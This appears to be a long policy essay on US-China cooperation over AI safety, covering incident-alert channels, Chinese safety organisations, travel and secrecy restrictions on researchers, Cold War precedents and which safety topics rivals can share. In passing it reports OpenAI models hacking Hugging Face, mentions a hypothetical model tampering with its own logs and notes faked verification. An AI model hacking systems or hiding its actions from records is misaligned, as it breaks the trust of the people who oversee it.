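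In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese company, OpenAI might have regarded it as a software fault, the White House as an embarrassment and Beijing as an American attack. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, had warned in May that governments could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. She had suggested joint exercises, exchanges on testing methods and mechanisms for communicating about AI incidents. A quick message from Washington could prevent such a mistake, but only if officials know when to send one and the people who receive it can judge whether it is true.

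According to Asia Society, officials with political power in both governments cannot assess advanced models, and the people who know how to test them often have no such power. Bessent and He, for example, are economic officials. Scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its American counterparts could help them by agreeing in advance on examples of incidents and on what evidence a warning should include. This would be similar to the glossary of nuclear terms that American and Chinese experts compiled in 2008, and neither side would have to reveal how its models work.

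Before Trump went to Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use the new dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. After the visit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that used AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI security risks and for AI that always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention the military agreement.

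### Image and substance

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He wanted a narrow dialogue and the greatest possible pressure through export controls. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that earlier efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

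On this view, CnAISDA and the conferences serve mainly to make China look responsible. Singer and colleagues, though much more hopeful than McGuire, also think the government backed the association largely to gain a part in global discussions. Domestic incentives instead favour expanding AI use and computing capacity. The State Council wants use of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and local officials compete to build computing centres. SCSP concludes that those who worry about extreme risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

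Much of China's safety work is addressed to a Chinese audience, which is the best reply to the claim that it serves only the government's image abroad. The government began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes soon afterwards, and in 2023 it required companies to assess the security of generative AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that China later added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law and has a standard for responding to AI emergencies. Foreigners pay little attention to such documents, and companies have to spend money to comply with the binding ones.

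The strictest rules concern political content. The 2023 assessments were mostly meant to stop chatbots from producing politically sensitive answers, and SCSP finds that companies worry more about breaking these rules than about future dangers. The rules show that Beijing can impose burdens on its AI companies when it wants to, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so to prevent a loss of control over AI.

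Technical work is harder to dismiss as publicity. Chinese researchers have built tests for whether a model will help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. In September and October 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that the new model GLM-5.3 had a staged release, that ByteDance had set up a safety department, and that Moonshot AI's model Kimi had new curbs on offensive hacking. Companies may take these steps partly to please regulators or customers, but the steps can still make the models safer.

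McGuire's charge of bad faith is strongest on chips. Chinese officials raised export controls in Geneva, and looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September 2026. It is reasonable to suspect that Beijing would trade safety promises for chips and then do little to keep them. Yet Beijing also took part in the New York talks, where chips were off the agenda, so it evidently has some other interest in AI safety. The American position is not very consistent either. On the day of the Washington summit, Trump publicly rejected new guardrails while Bessent's proposal for an incident channel was under consideration. China would give better evidence of good faith by using that channel to report an embarrassing failure of its own than by making any speech.

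### Concordia's findings on Chinese models

Concordia's independence is easier to judge, because it publishes results that Chinese companies might dislike. It runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and it has published tests of how reliably DeepSeek's models refuse requests for dangerous biological information. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

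These findings are unwelcome for an industry that the government wants to promote, but Concordia shared them in China as well as abroad. It launched the new version of its platform on 19 July at the World AI Conference, the country's biggest AI gathering, in the week that Xi attended.

But criticising a model is much safer in China than criticising the party. The regulator itself was warning about loss of control by September, so Concordia's figures supported an official concern and may have helped officials who wanted companies to take that risk seriously. Concordia also has a conflict of interest, because it wrote its risk framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops models.

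Open-weight models are a harder test. China's leading companies release the weights of many of their best models, and the government presents this as a benefit to poorer countries. When Fu Ying introduced CnAISDA in 2025, she defended open models against Bengio's warnings. She accepted that criminals might misuse them more easily but argued that their openness helps people find problems. In September 2026 Concordia published an article on whether it was safe for China to release the weights of its best models, and on how the country weighs the risks and benefits. If Concordia's own tests showed that a particular Chinese model was too dangerous to release, it would have to decide whether to say so before the company published the weights, while a warning could still make a difference.

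## Travel bans, secrecy laws and prosecutions: the risks to researchers today

When Concordia AI's staff visited OpenAI in October 2026, some of the engineers who build China's best models could not leave the country without government permission. In early 2025, the government had advised leading AI experts to avoid the United States. By September 2026, it required some of them to get approval for any foreign trip and had told several that their families needed approval too.

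### From advice to permission

Chinese academics were already used to such controls. Since 2016 the education ministry has required them to get their university's approval for foreign trips and collaborations, according to Michigan Public (2022), an American radio station. In September 2020 universities began applying the same rule to online events held by international organisations. Most of China's leading AI engineers work for private companies, which had more freedom.

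At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), executives were to avoid America and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went had to report their plans first, and afterwards tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) noted that these were warnings from officials in China's technology hubs, not an official ban.

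Soon afterwards, the news site The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key employees, especially those in research and development (relayed in NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*). According to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, nobody had confirmed whether the company or the state ordered this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

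On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign travel by people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important, at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026)). Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not necessarily need permission. The full report, carried in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), describes the people affected as founders, researchers and executives. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer, so the rules could cover a junior engineer with rare knowledge but not her manager.

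According to a summary by Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval, even for short trips. This was not a blanket ban on leaving, and it was unclear whether it applied to the family of everyone on the list. A researcher whose children are in China has a strong reason to come home, so the rule also makes it less risky for the government to approve researchers' trips.

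Both Bloomberg reports rely on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions in May. But the government has published a regulation on leaving and entering China, which took effect on 15 September. It lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on technology exports in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Bans for the other offences in the same article last from six months to three years, but this one has no fixed limit (Zhou, *China's new exit and entry regulation*, 2026). Officials must normally explain a ban in writing, but they can withhold notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher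 may first hear of the ban at the airport.

In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan (2026) stress that the regulation does not create a general exit-approval system. In their reading, it also does not let officials keep people in China merely because of their job or employer. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of officials choosing people for the importance of their work. That practice may rest on an older law, which lets central departments stop people from leaving if they think the departure could endanger national security or interests.

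### Manus, leaks and hostages

Fear of leaks is the one motive common to every report. According to the Journal, officials worried that experts abroad would give away confidential information about China's progress. They also worried that the United States might have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations, as they believed it had done when Canada arrested a Huawei executive at its request in 2018.

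Officials had another reason to worry when Meta bought Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, for about $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. Bloomberg's sources said the approval rules were not necessarily linked to the Manus case, and the advice of early 2025 came before the sale, so it probably hardened a policy that officials already wanted.

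The policy could also drive away the people it is meant to keep. An ambitious engineer who expects to need permission later has a reason to emigrate early, before anyone considers her important. Bloomberg raised this danger in both reports.

### Who can still travel

Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University went to London in April 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Concordia AI's staff toured the United States that October. Professors, policy specialists and people at independent organisations can evidently still go abroad, at least when their institutions approve. Engineers at the leading companies can go if they are not on the list or if officials agree to the trip. But nobody outside the government knows how long the list is, and Bloomberg's sources expected it to grow.

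The restrictions mainly affect people who could describe how a frontier model behaved during training. Foreigners can still meet the scientists who advise the government, but those scientists often know about the newest models only from published tests or what the companies tell them.

Americans who go to China may not be able to meet its technology companies. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on its first such trip in seven years. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that they met officials, think tank experts and business representatives, but that some of China's leading technology companies would not see them. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called the refusal "itself a data point".

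But the refusal is weak evidence about scientific contact. The commission collects material for an annual report on China's military, economic and technological development, and the visitors arrived as the US government was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. A company's lawyers would have advised against the meeting even if Beijing had no objection. Analysts saw the refusal as part of a more selective Chinese approach to AI diplomacy, but no published evidence shows that an official told the companies to refuse.

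### How the law reaches unclassified work

The State Secrets Law, available in English in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests and that officials have identified through legal procedures. If this were the only rule, a researcher could ask whether a document was classified and rely on the answer.

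The 2024 revision also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but whose disclosure would have some negative effect. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) finds it unclear what counts as one. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* finds less cause for concern, because the concept has always applied mainly to government staff. The provision covers government agencies and related entities, so it is more likely to affect someone at a state laboratory or public university than an engineer at DeepSeek.

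The Counter-Espionage Law is broader. Until July 2023 it counted only the passing of secrets or intelligence as espionage. It now covers any document, data or object that bears on national security, and does not define what that means. The US government's counter-intelligence centre (NCSC, 2023) warned that this creates legal risks for academics and researchers as well as companies. The agency describes the law's wording accurately, though it has its own reasons to make China sound dangerous.

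Suppose an engineer at a private Chinese company finds in testing that an unreleased model can break into bank servers, and she describes the unclassified results to a foreign colleague over dinner. The results are not a state secret unless officials have identified them as one, and they are probably not a work secret, since she does not work for the state. But a prosecutor could call them data related to national security. The testing method might also count as controlled technology, which could make the conversation an illegal export. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether even "oral communications" could transfer controlled technology abroad, and they name AI researchers among the staff who need particular care. If the commerce ministry decided that the engineer had broken the export rules, it could bar her indefinitely from leaving China.

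Officials have also classified material after someone passed it on. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist born in China, to eight years in prison for arranging the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells. His defenders said the information had been commercially available and that the authorities declared it secret only after the sale.

No prosecution of a Chinese researcher for AI safety work is publicly known. The reported travel restrictions concern competition and leaks, not warnings about dangerous models, and Chinese scientists have signed several such warnings under their own names. This is encouraging, but a case might not become public. Chinese courts hear state secrets cases behind closed doors, and the authorities can impose an exit ban without telling the person affected. Lesser penalties are even harder to detect. The authorities closed Zhang Yongzhen's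 laboratory the day after the coronavirus genome was published, but he never faced a trial. An AI researcher seems more likely to be punished with a lost promotion, a cancelled grant or a refused trip than with prison, and foreign colleagues might never learn the reason.

### The physicists of Novosibirsk

A Chinese researcher may assume, as Russian physicists who had followed the clearance rules did, that a talk is safe once her employer has approved it.

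The Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk studies how air flows around objects at many times the speed of sound. The work applies to spacecraft and hypersonic missiles. In June 2022 the Russian authorities arrested Anatoly Maslov, one of the institute's leading researchers, for treason. They arrested the institute's director, Alexander Shiplyuk, that August and a third scientist there, Valery Zvegintsev, the following April.

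In May 2023 the institute's staff published an open letter defending the three men, who had given talks at international conferences, published in journals and joined international projects as part of their jobs. The institute's expert commission had repeatedly checked the material for restricted information and found none. The staff wrote that any article or report could now lead to a charge of treason, and that they no longer understood how to do their work. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that the accusations were serious and that the security services were doing their job.

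Courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in May 2024 and Shiplyuk to 15 years that September. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of handing over classified material at a 2017 conference in China. He maintained that the information was freely available online. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot rule out that prosecutors had evidence of something besides the cleared work.

Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist at another Novosibirsk institute, was under even closer supervision. His family said that the security service, the FSB, had checked the lectures he gave in China and sent an officer with him. In the summer of 2022, when he was dying of pancreatic cancer, FSB officers took him from a hospital bed and flew him to a Moscow prison, and he died within days.

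Clearance failed to protect these men because the people who gave it did not decide whether to prosecute. An institute's commission checks a paper against the secrecy rules in force at the time. Investigators can appoint their own experts years later and apply their own view of what was sensitive, and by then relations with the foreign country may have changed. The Novosibirsk institute had worked with Western partners when the Russian government encouraged such collaboration, but by the time of the arrests Russia was at war in Ukraine.

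Chinese AI researchers are in less danger than the Novosibirsk physicists were. Most do not work on weapons, and their government is not using treason trials to frighten their institutes. But authority is divided in the same way in China, where Song and Guan note that permission from a person's own organisation does not stop another authority from imposing an exit ban. The Novosibirsk physicists had tried to obey their government, unlike Sakharov and Orlov, who were sent to exile and prison after knowingly defying theirs.

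### Pressure from the United States

A Chinese researcher who gets permission to leave may still be unable to enter the United States. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that Washington believes support China's military. It can exclude someone because of where she studied, regardless of what she works on now. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but within weeks President Trump said Chinese students were welcome. Such rapid changes make it hard for organisers to plan conferences.

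American scientists face legal restrictions too. Those with federal grants must disclose their foreign positions and funding, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars them from foreign recruitment programmes that the government considers malign. Under export rules, telling a Chinese colleague about controlled technology can count as exporting it to China, even if the conversation takes place in California. Published research is generally exempt, so discussing openly available papers is safer for both sides.

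Many scientists still remember the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. Several of its cases against academics were about whether the accused had disclosed Chinese affiliations or money, not about stolen secrets. The government arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury could not agree on a verdict. The department ended the programme in February 2022, conceding that it had created a harmful perception of bias. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive it.

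Chen and Hu could defend themselves in public, and both were cleared. A defendant in a closed Russian or Chinese trial has little hope of either. Chen and Hu still lost a year or more of work, and their cases make Beijing's warnings about detention in America more believable to Chinese scientists.

Sanctions have disrupted even ordinary scientific meetings. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, announced that it would not accept papers from organisations on a US sanctions list. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that senior Chinese researchers resigned in protest and that the China Computer Federation urged scientists to disengage unless the rule changed. The organisers then blamed an "institutional miscommunication" and wrote that they welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions and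 individuals", as in previous years. A boycott would have removed one of the few places where young Chinese and American researchers can meet without either government arranging it.

### What foreign partners can do

The simplest precaution is to meet in China. Chinese researchers then need no exit permit or American visa, and those whose employers hold their passports can also attend. The scientists' dialogues did this for their Beijing and Shanghai sessions. But the hosts have more control over who attends, and participants may speak less freely.

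Foreign guests also face some of the risk. Chinese law lets the authorities stop foreign criminal suspects from leaving the country. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre that advises companies on export controls, thinks these rules could also apply to foreigners who break Chinese export law. An American AI company may therefore refuse to send its most knowledgeable employees.

Meeting in a third country such as Singapore avoids the need for an American visa and puts both groups on neutral ground. But anyone on the Chinese list still needs approval, and the 2025 advice also discouraged travel to American allies, which makes London or Tokyo harder than Singapore. Travel also costs more and usually limits the meeting to senior people. Video calls are cheaper, but Chinese academics may need their university's permission for them too, and neither side can be sure who is listening.

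Organisers can also leave out who said what, as Pugwash did. A participant can then criticise a Chinese company's safety tests without seeing the remark under her name in a newspaper. Anonymity makes the remarks less credible, because an official in Washington who reads that "a Chinese expert" fears loss of control cannot tell whether the expert was Xue Lan or a doctoral student. Hiding the meeting itself would be a mistake, because a Chinese participant may have to report whom she met, and a secret meeting will look much worse to a security officer than a dull public one. For the same reason, foreigners should not promise that anything will stay secret from the Chinese government.

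Avoiding questions about internal company facts is safer still. A foreign researcher can ask what records a company would need to catch a model tampering with its logs, instead of asking whether a specific company's new model has ever done so. The answer may be just as useful to an engineer, and it reveals nothing about a particular product. But foreigners then don't learn about real incidents in unreleased models, which they most need to know about.

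A Chinese company can get into trouble in China over information that none of its employees there disclosed. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing DeepSeek and Moonshot of feeding their users' conversations into its model Claude. China's internet regulator began to examine both companies, according to a Gizmodo story relayed by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. After such an inquiry, managers will want to know which employees have been talking to Americans.

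Above all, the Chinese researcher should set the terms, since she knows her employer and will bear the consequences. She can decide whether to attend, which subjects to avoid, what to put in writing and whether her name appears. Under the September regulation, whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and officials can stop a traveller who has supplied false documents. An organiser who calls a policy dialogue a technical conference to make approval easier could therefore get her into trouble. Sending questions and slides early also helps, because she can then have them cleared and keep a record of the clearance.

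All this makes conversations slower and stiffer, much like the 1988 meeting in Beijing where CISAC's members sat through prepared papers. It also gives the researcher's employer, and indirectly the government, a veto over the agenda. When she declines to discuss a subject, her foreign colleagues will not know whether she is being careful or following instructions, and they should not press her about it.

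## What separates the channels that worked from those that failed

Soviet and Chinese scientists with official permission were usually safer than those without it, but permission has not reliably predicted whether a channel worked. Soviet officials approved the talks on biological weapons, and those talks helped to protect a secret programme. Zhang Yongzhen released the SARS-CoV-2 genome without approval, and within a week companies were announcing tests for the virus.

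| Case | Who permitted it | What passed | Effect on policy | Cost to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and missile defence | Soviet party leadership | An argument about policy | About an even chance of a decisive effect on the 1972 treaty | Critics called the Americans dupes |
| Andrei Sakharov | The leadership until 1968, then nobody until 1986 | Policy arguments, then public dissent | Possibly the form of the 1963 treaty; little in 1987 | Loss of his weapons work, almost seven years of exile |
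| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Central Committee | Technical methods and measurements | Helped supporters of a test ban in Congress | None visible |
| Talks on Soviet biological weapons | Soviet government and military | General ideas about inspection, and a false story about anthrax | None on the programme | None known for the delegates; Pasechnik and Alibek told the truth only after defecting |
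| CISAC and China's weapons scientists | Central Military Commission | Policy arguments | Helped prepare China for the test ban | None known |
| Exchange between weapons laboratories | Chinese weapons academy, US State Department | Methods for guarding nuclear material | Little before it ended in 1999 | Ridicule at home for the Chinese hosts |
| Zhang Yongzhen | Nobody | A fact, the virus's genome | State laboratories published theirs | A closed laboratory and lost partnerships |
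| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Officials, at least tacitly | Policy arguments | Traces in Chinese safety frameworks | None known |
| Chinese AI safety organisations | Officials, at least tacitly | Test results and policy arguments | Some ideas in company pledges and frameworks | None known |

In the cases that went best, listeners could check most of what the scientist told them. They could check Zhang's genome and the recordings from Kazakhstan, though not the tainted-meat story. A Soviet physicist could work through the argument against missile defence by hand.

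This helps to explain why scientists believed each other, but not why governments acted or failed to act. Nine cases cannot settle that question. Historians and journalists write about contacts that led to a treaty or a scandal, so if a scientist privately talked a minister out of a decision, probably nobody knows about it. But the cases do show where the main explanations are weak.

### Persuading one leader

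Evangelista argues that in a centralised state, few foreign ideas reach the people who decide. But if someone like Yevgeny Velikhov brings them one and the leader accepts it, no parliament, court or newspaper can stop it. In the United States, almost anyone can get a hearing for an idea, but many people can then obstruct it.

Most senior American officials were unenthusiastic about the seismic stations, according to *The paradox of state strength*, but middle-ranking and junior staff made many of the decisions, following their usual procedures. As a result, export licences for sensitive equipment went through fairly smoothly, while the visas, which should have been routine, ran into trouble. In Moscow, by contrast, the question went up to Gorbachev.

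The loosening of the Soviet system after 1989 gave Evangelista something like an experiment, though a messy one, because the economy and then the country were collapsing at the same time. Campaigners against nuclear testing could now speak to members of parliament and work with a mass movement in Kazakhstan, but their opponents had the same freedom. Military officers in the new parliament argued for more tests, and supporters of missile defence could also form coalitions across borders. American scientists in the test ban campaign gained influence under President Clinton while their Russian partners were losing theirs. The new openness did produce some results, including the closure of the Semipalatinsk test site in 1991 after large protests.

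Other cases fit the theory less well. Gorbachev was listening to Velikhov's advice in February 1987, yet the Central Committee refused to open the laser site at Sary Shagan. The biological weapons programme continued under Gorbachev even after the British prime minister confronted him about it. Gorbachev may not have been persuaded, or he may have been unable to make his officials obey, and testing the theory requires knowing which. The reasoning could also be circular, because if historians infer from a policy change that a leader was persuaded, persuasion will always seem to work.

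Power in China has become more concentrated under Xi Jinping. Evangelista's article implies that this should make access harder and successful persuasion more valuable, other things being equal. But in his 2023 slides he was unsure how far the Soviet experience applied to China. He asked whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to the leadership, and whether leaders could carry out the scientists' advice if the rest of the security establishment objected. If leaders could not, persuading them would achieve much less.

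China offers one encouraging precedent, Deng Xiaoping's 1986 decision to overrule the weapons programme and end nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Scientists' access to the leader is more doubtful, because no AI scientist is known to be as close to Xi as Velikhov was to Gorbachev. Even a centralised state may leave a question unsettled when its leaders have more urgent things to do, as the Chinese government did when it avoided choosing a single AI safety institute.

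### An American idea that spread

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts first worked out a shared view of arms control among themselves. They included economists who studied strategy and physicists who advised the president. They belonged to several factions, but they all believed that the best way to prevent nuclear war was to make sure neither side could gain from striking first. Adler then asks how this idea reached Moscow.

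Most American generals found this odd, because it seemed to imply that they should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles, and should not defend American cities even if they could. But the idea caught on. A journal devoted an issue to arms control in 1960, and an expanded book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. The American government then adopted the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation. From there they spread to the Soviet Union and into the treaty of 1972.

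In this account, Pugwash was one of several routes, and the decisive step was the American government adopting the idea. That fits the missile defence case, in which Soviet leaders also heard the argument from American officials. Fear may also have helped. Adler cites researchers who saw no interest in such ideas among Soviet military planners in the early 1960s, and another who noticed some change after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

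The talks on biological weapons show that experts can agree and still achieve little. The two delegations quickly agreed that such weapons were dangerous and useless to a superpower, but other Soviet scientists were building them at the time. In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa*, the Spanish version of an article on expert networks, Adler and Haas (1992) accept that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts have developed.

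Adler's theory predicts little about China until Washington adopts its own view and negotiates on it. Washington has been inconsistent. In early 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", but in September 2026 the administration proposed a channel for AI incidents. Chinese and Western scientists have also formed their views of AI risk together, so there is no single American doctrine to spread.

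*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries, line by line and in the original languages. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both countries' documents raised concerns about unreliable systems and about users not knowing how a system works. The comparison left out international declarations, so it shows what each country tells its own people. But it used documents collected in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order by President Biden that Trump later cancelled, so some of the overlap was with a policy that no longer exists.

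### The realist reply

Realists, who explain foreign policy by states' pursuit of power and security, explain the deal without either theory. In their view, parity, cost and fear of war had already made the leaders want a deal, and the scientists gave them the language to describe it.

Adler himself lists Soviet motives of this kind. Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted a treaty to preserve the new equality between the two countries, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. Evangelista adds the memory of the Second World War, and quotes Khrushchev's remark that "missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them", so a country needs only so many. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes how American leaders also used arms control in the 1960s and 1970s to manage the dispute over divided Germany and to deal with the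 spread of nuclear technology to poorer countries.

The realist account explains timing well. China stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996, once its designers had most of the data they wanted, and no American argument had brought the date forward. The account is weaker at explaining what governments agree to. For example, it does not explain why Soviet leaders gave up missile defences in particular.

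It also does not easily explain Soviet openness in the late 1980s. The American negotiator Paul Nitze thought Moscow had accepted inspections because it expected to learn more from them than the Americans would. Evangelista replies that when the Soviets opened the Krasnoyarsk radar and their laser laboratories, they did not get to inspect American sites in return. This is a good answer to Nitze, though Moscow still had a selfish reason to open its sites, since it wanted to win over Congress and Western opinion.

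The realist argument is discouraging when applied to AI. The Soviet Union signed once it had caught up, while China is still behind and its economy, unlike the Soviet one, has been growing relative to America's. Cost is a much weaker reason for restraint with AI than with interceptors, because companies can earn money by selling models. The United States and China still share some fears, mainly of criminals and terrorists with powerful models and of accidents that look like attacks. A realist would therefore expect narrow agreements on those subjects, such as the incident channel that the White House announced in September 2026.

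Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China wants limits on AI because it intends to cheat and because a slowdown would hurt the leader more than the country catching up. They recommend denying China chips and manufacturing tools instead. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their warning about cheating, since it broke a treaty that had no inspections. But the Soviet Union seems to have kept to its limit on underground nuclear tests, which other countries could measure.

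Their prediction about a slowdown fared badly within months. When Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry called the proposal fearmongering. A realist can answer that Beijing saw no advantage in this proposal because it would have preserved the American lead. That may be true, but the argument is hard to test because it can explain both acceptance and rejection.

Governments seem willing to make a deal when it serves their interests, and experts have more influence over the terms than over that willingness. Chinese scientists may therefore have some influence over the terms of an agreement, but they cannot make governments willing to reach one.

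### Private companies and crowded contacts

The governments that signed the 1972 treaty owned the missiles, but private companies build frontier AI, so a leader who accepts an argument still has to get those companies to act on it. By Evangelista's theory, China has the advantage here. Since 2023 Beijing has required companies to assess the security of generative AI, while an American president would have to deal with Congress, the courts and several rich companies. But safety also depends on engineers' judgement when a test result looks odd, and an order from the top cannot supply that.

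Companies can also learn from each other without waiting for their governments. Zhipu AI signed the same safety commitments as Western developers in Seoul in 2024, and Concordia AI briefed OpenAI's staff directly. A safety norm could spread this way among developers before either government adopted it. Such a norm would be fragile, since a company can drop a voluntary practice when a rival gets ahead.

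Chinese and American researchers are also in much closer contact than Soviet and American scientists ever were. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. The contact began long before the worry about AI safety. Microsoft set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI.

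Evangelista concludes that contacts between Chinese and American arms control scientists are no longer so "special". This is even more true of AI. In 1964 a Soviet physicist might have had to travel to India to hear a new American argument about missile defence, whereas a student in Shanghai can now read a new safety paper on the day it appears. Such easy access makes it very hard to tell which meeting, if any, changed someone's mind, and it means that foreign organisers add little by introducing researchers to each other. Contact with officials, and with people who have seen how unreleased models behave, is still scarce.

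### Which safety topics rivals can share

AI safety research often makes the model better, whereas a lock on a nuclear warhead does not make the explosion any bigger. One standard safety method trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to insult users or help criminals, but also more useful and easier to sell. RAND points out that the same method can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom.

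Other safety work can help a rival in less direct ways. A test of how well a model hacks can also be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has sometimes inspired more efficient designs, which would especially help Chinese developers short of advanced chips. An owner may also take more risks with a safer model. American officials similarly worried that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had secure locks for them.

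Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety work for four kinds of risk. They asked whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
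| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as the steps a developer should take when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They work well because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main risk is political, since countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

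Verification does well because an inspector only has to confirm a claim, not learn anything new about the model. Suppose the two countries agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would need to know how much computing the run had used, but not what the model had learned. She might still notice what hardware the company had and how it guarded the building. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, reduced a similar risk by limiting in advance how much detail the cameras could record. One partner could also hide a flaw in the checking software and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people to find such flaws.

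Dodge and Hochberg think verification of this kind is almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would see no difference. (They say that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.) They are right about how people use models. Limits on building models might be easier to check, because training takes large numbers of chips, and Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible part of the problem. They add that smugglers and cloud services already get around American chip controls, so any inspection would have to allow for that.

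The ratings are judgements, and they cover the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so a topic can be rated safe to share because it does not matter much. The methods for checking how much computing a company has used are also at an early stage. Some of the people who made the ratings have an interest in the result. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues, and Yoshua Bengio helped found the dialogues. The dialogue in Venice had called for work on verification.

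The non-technical subjects RAND prefers include red lines and how to run a safety institute. The United States might even learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of it and American officials had little experience with it. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most American techniques anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if progress became much faster.

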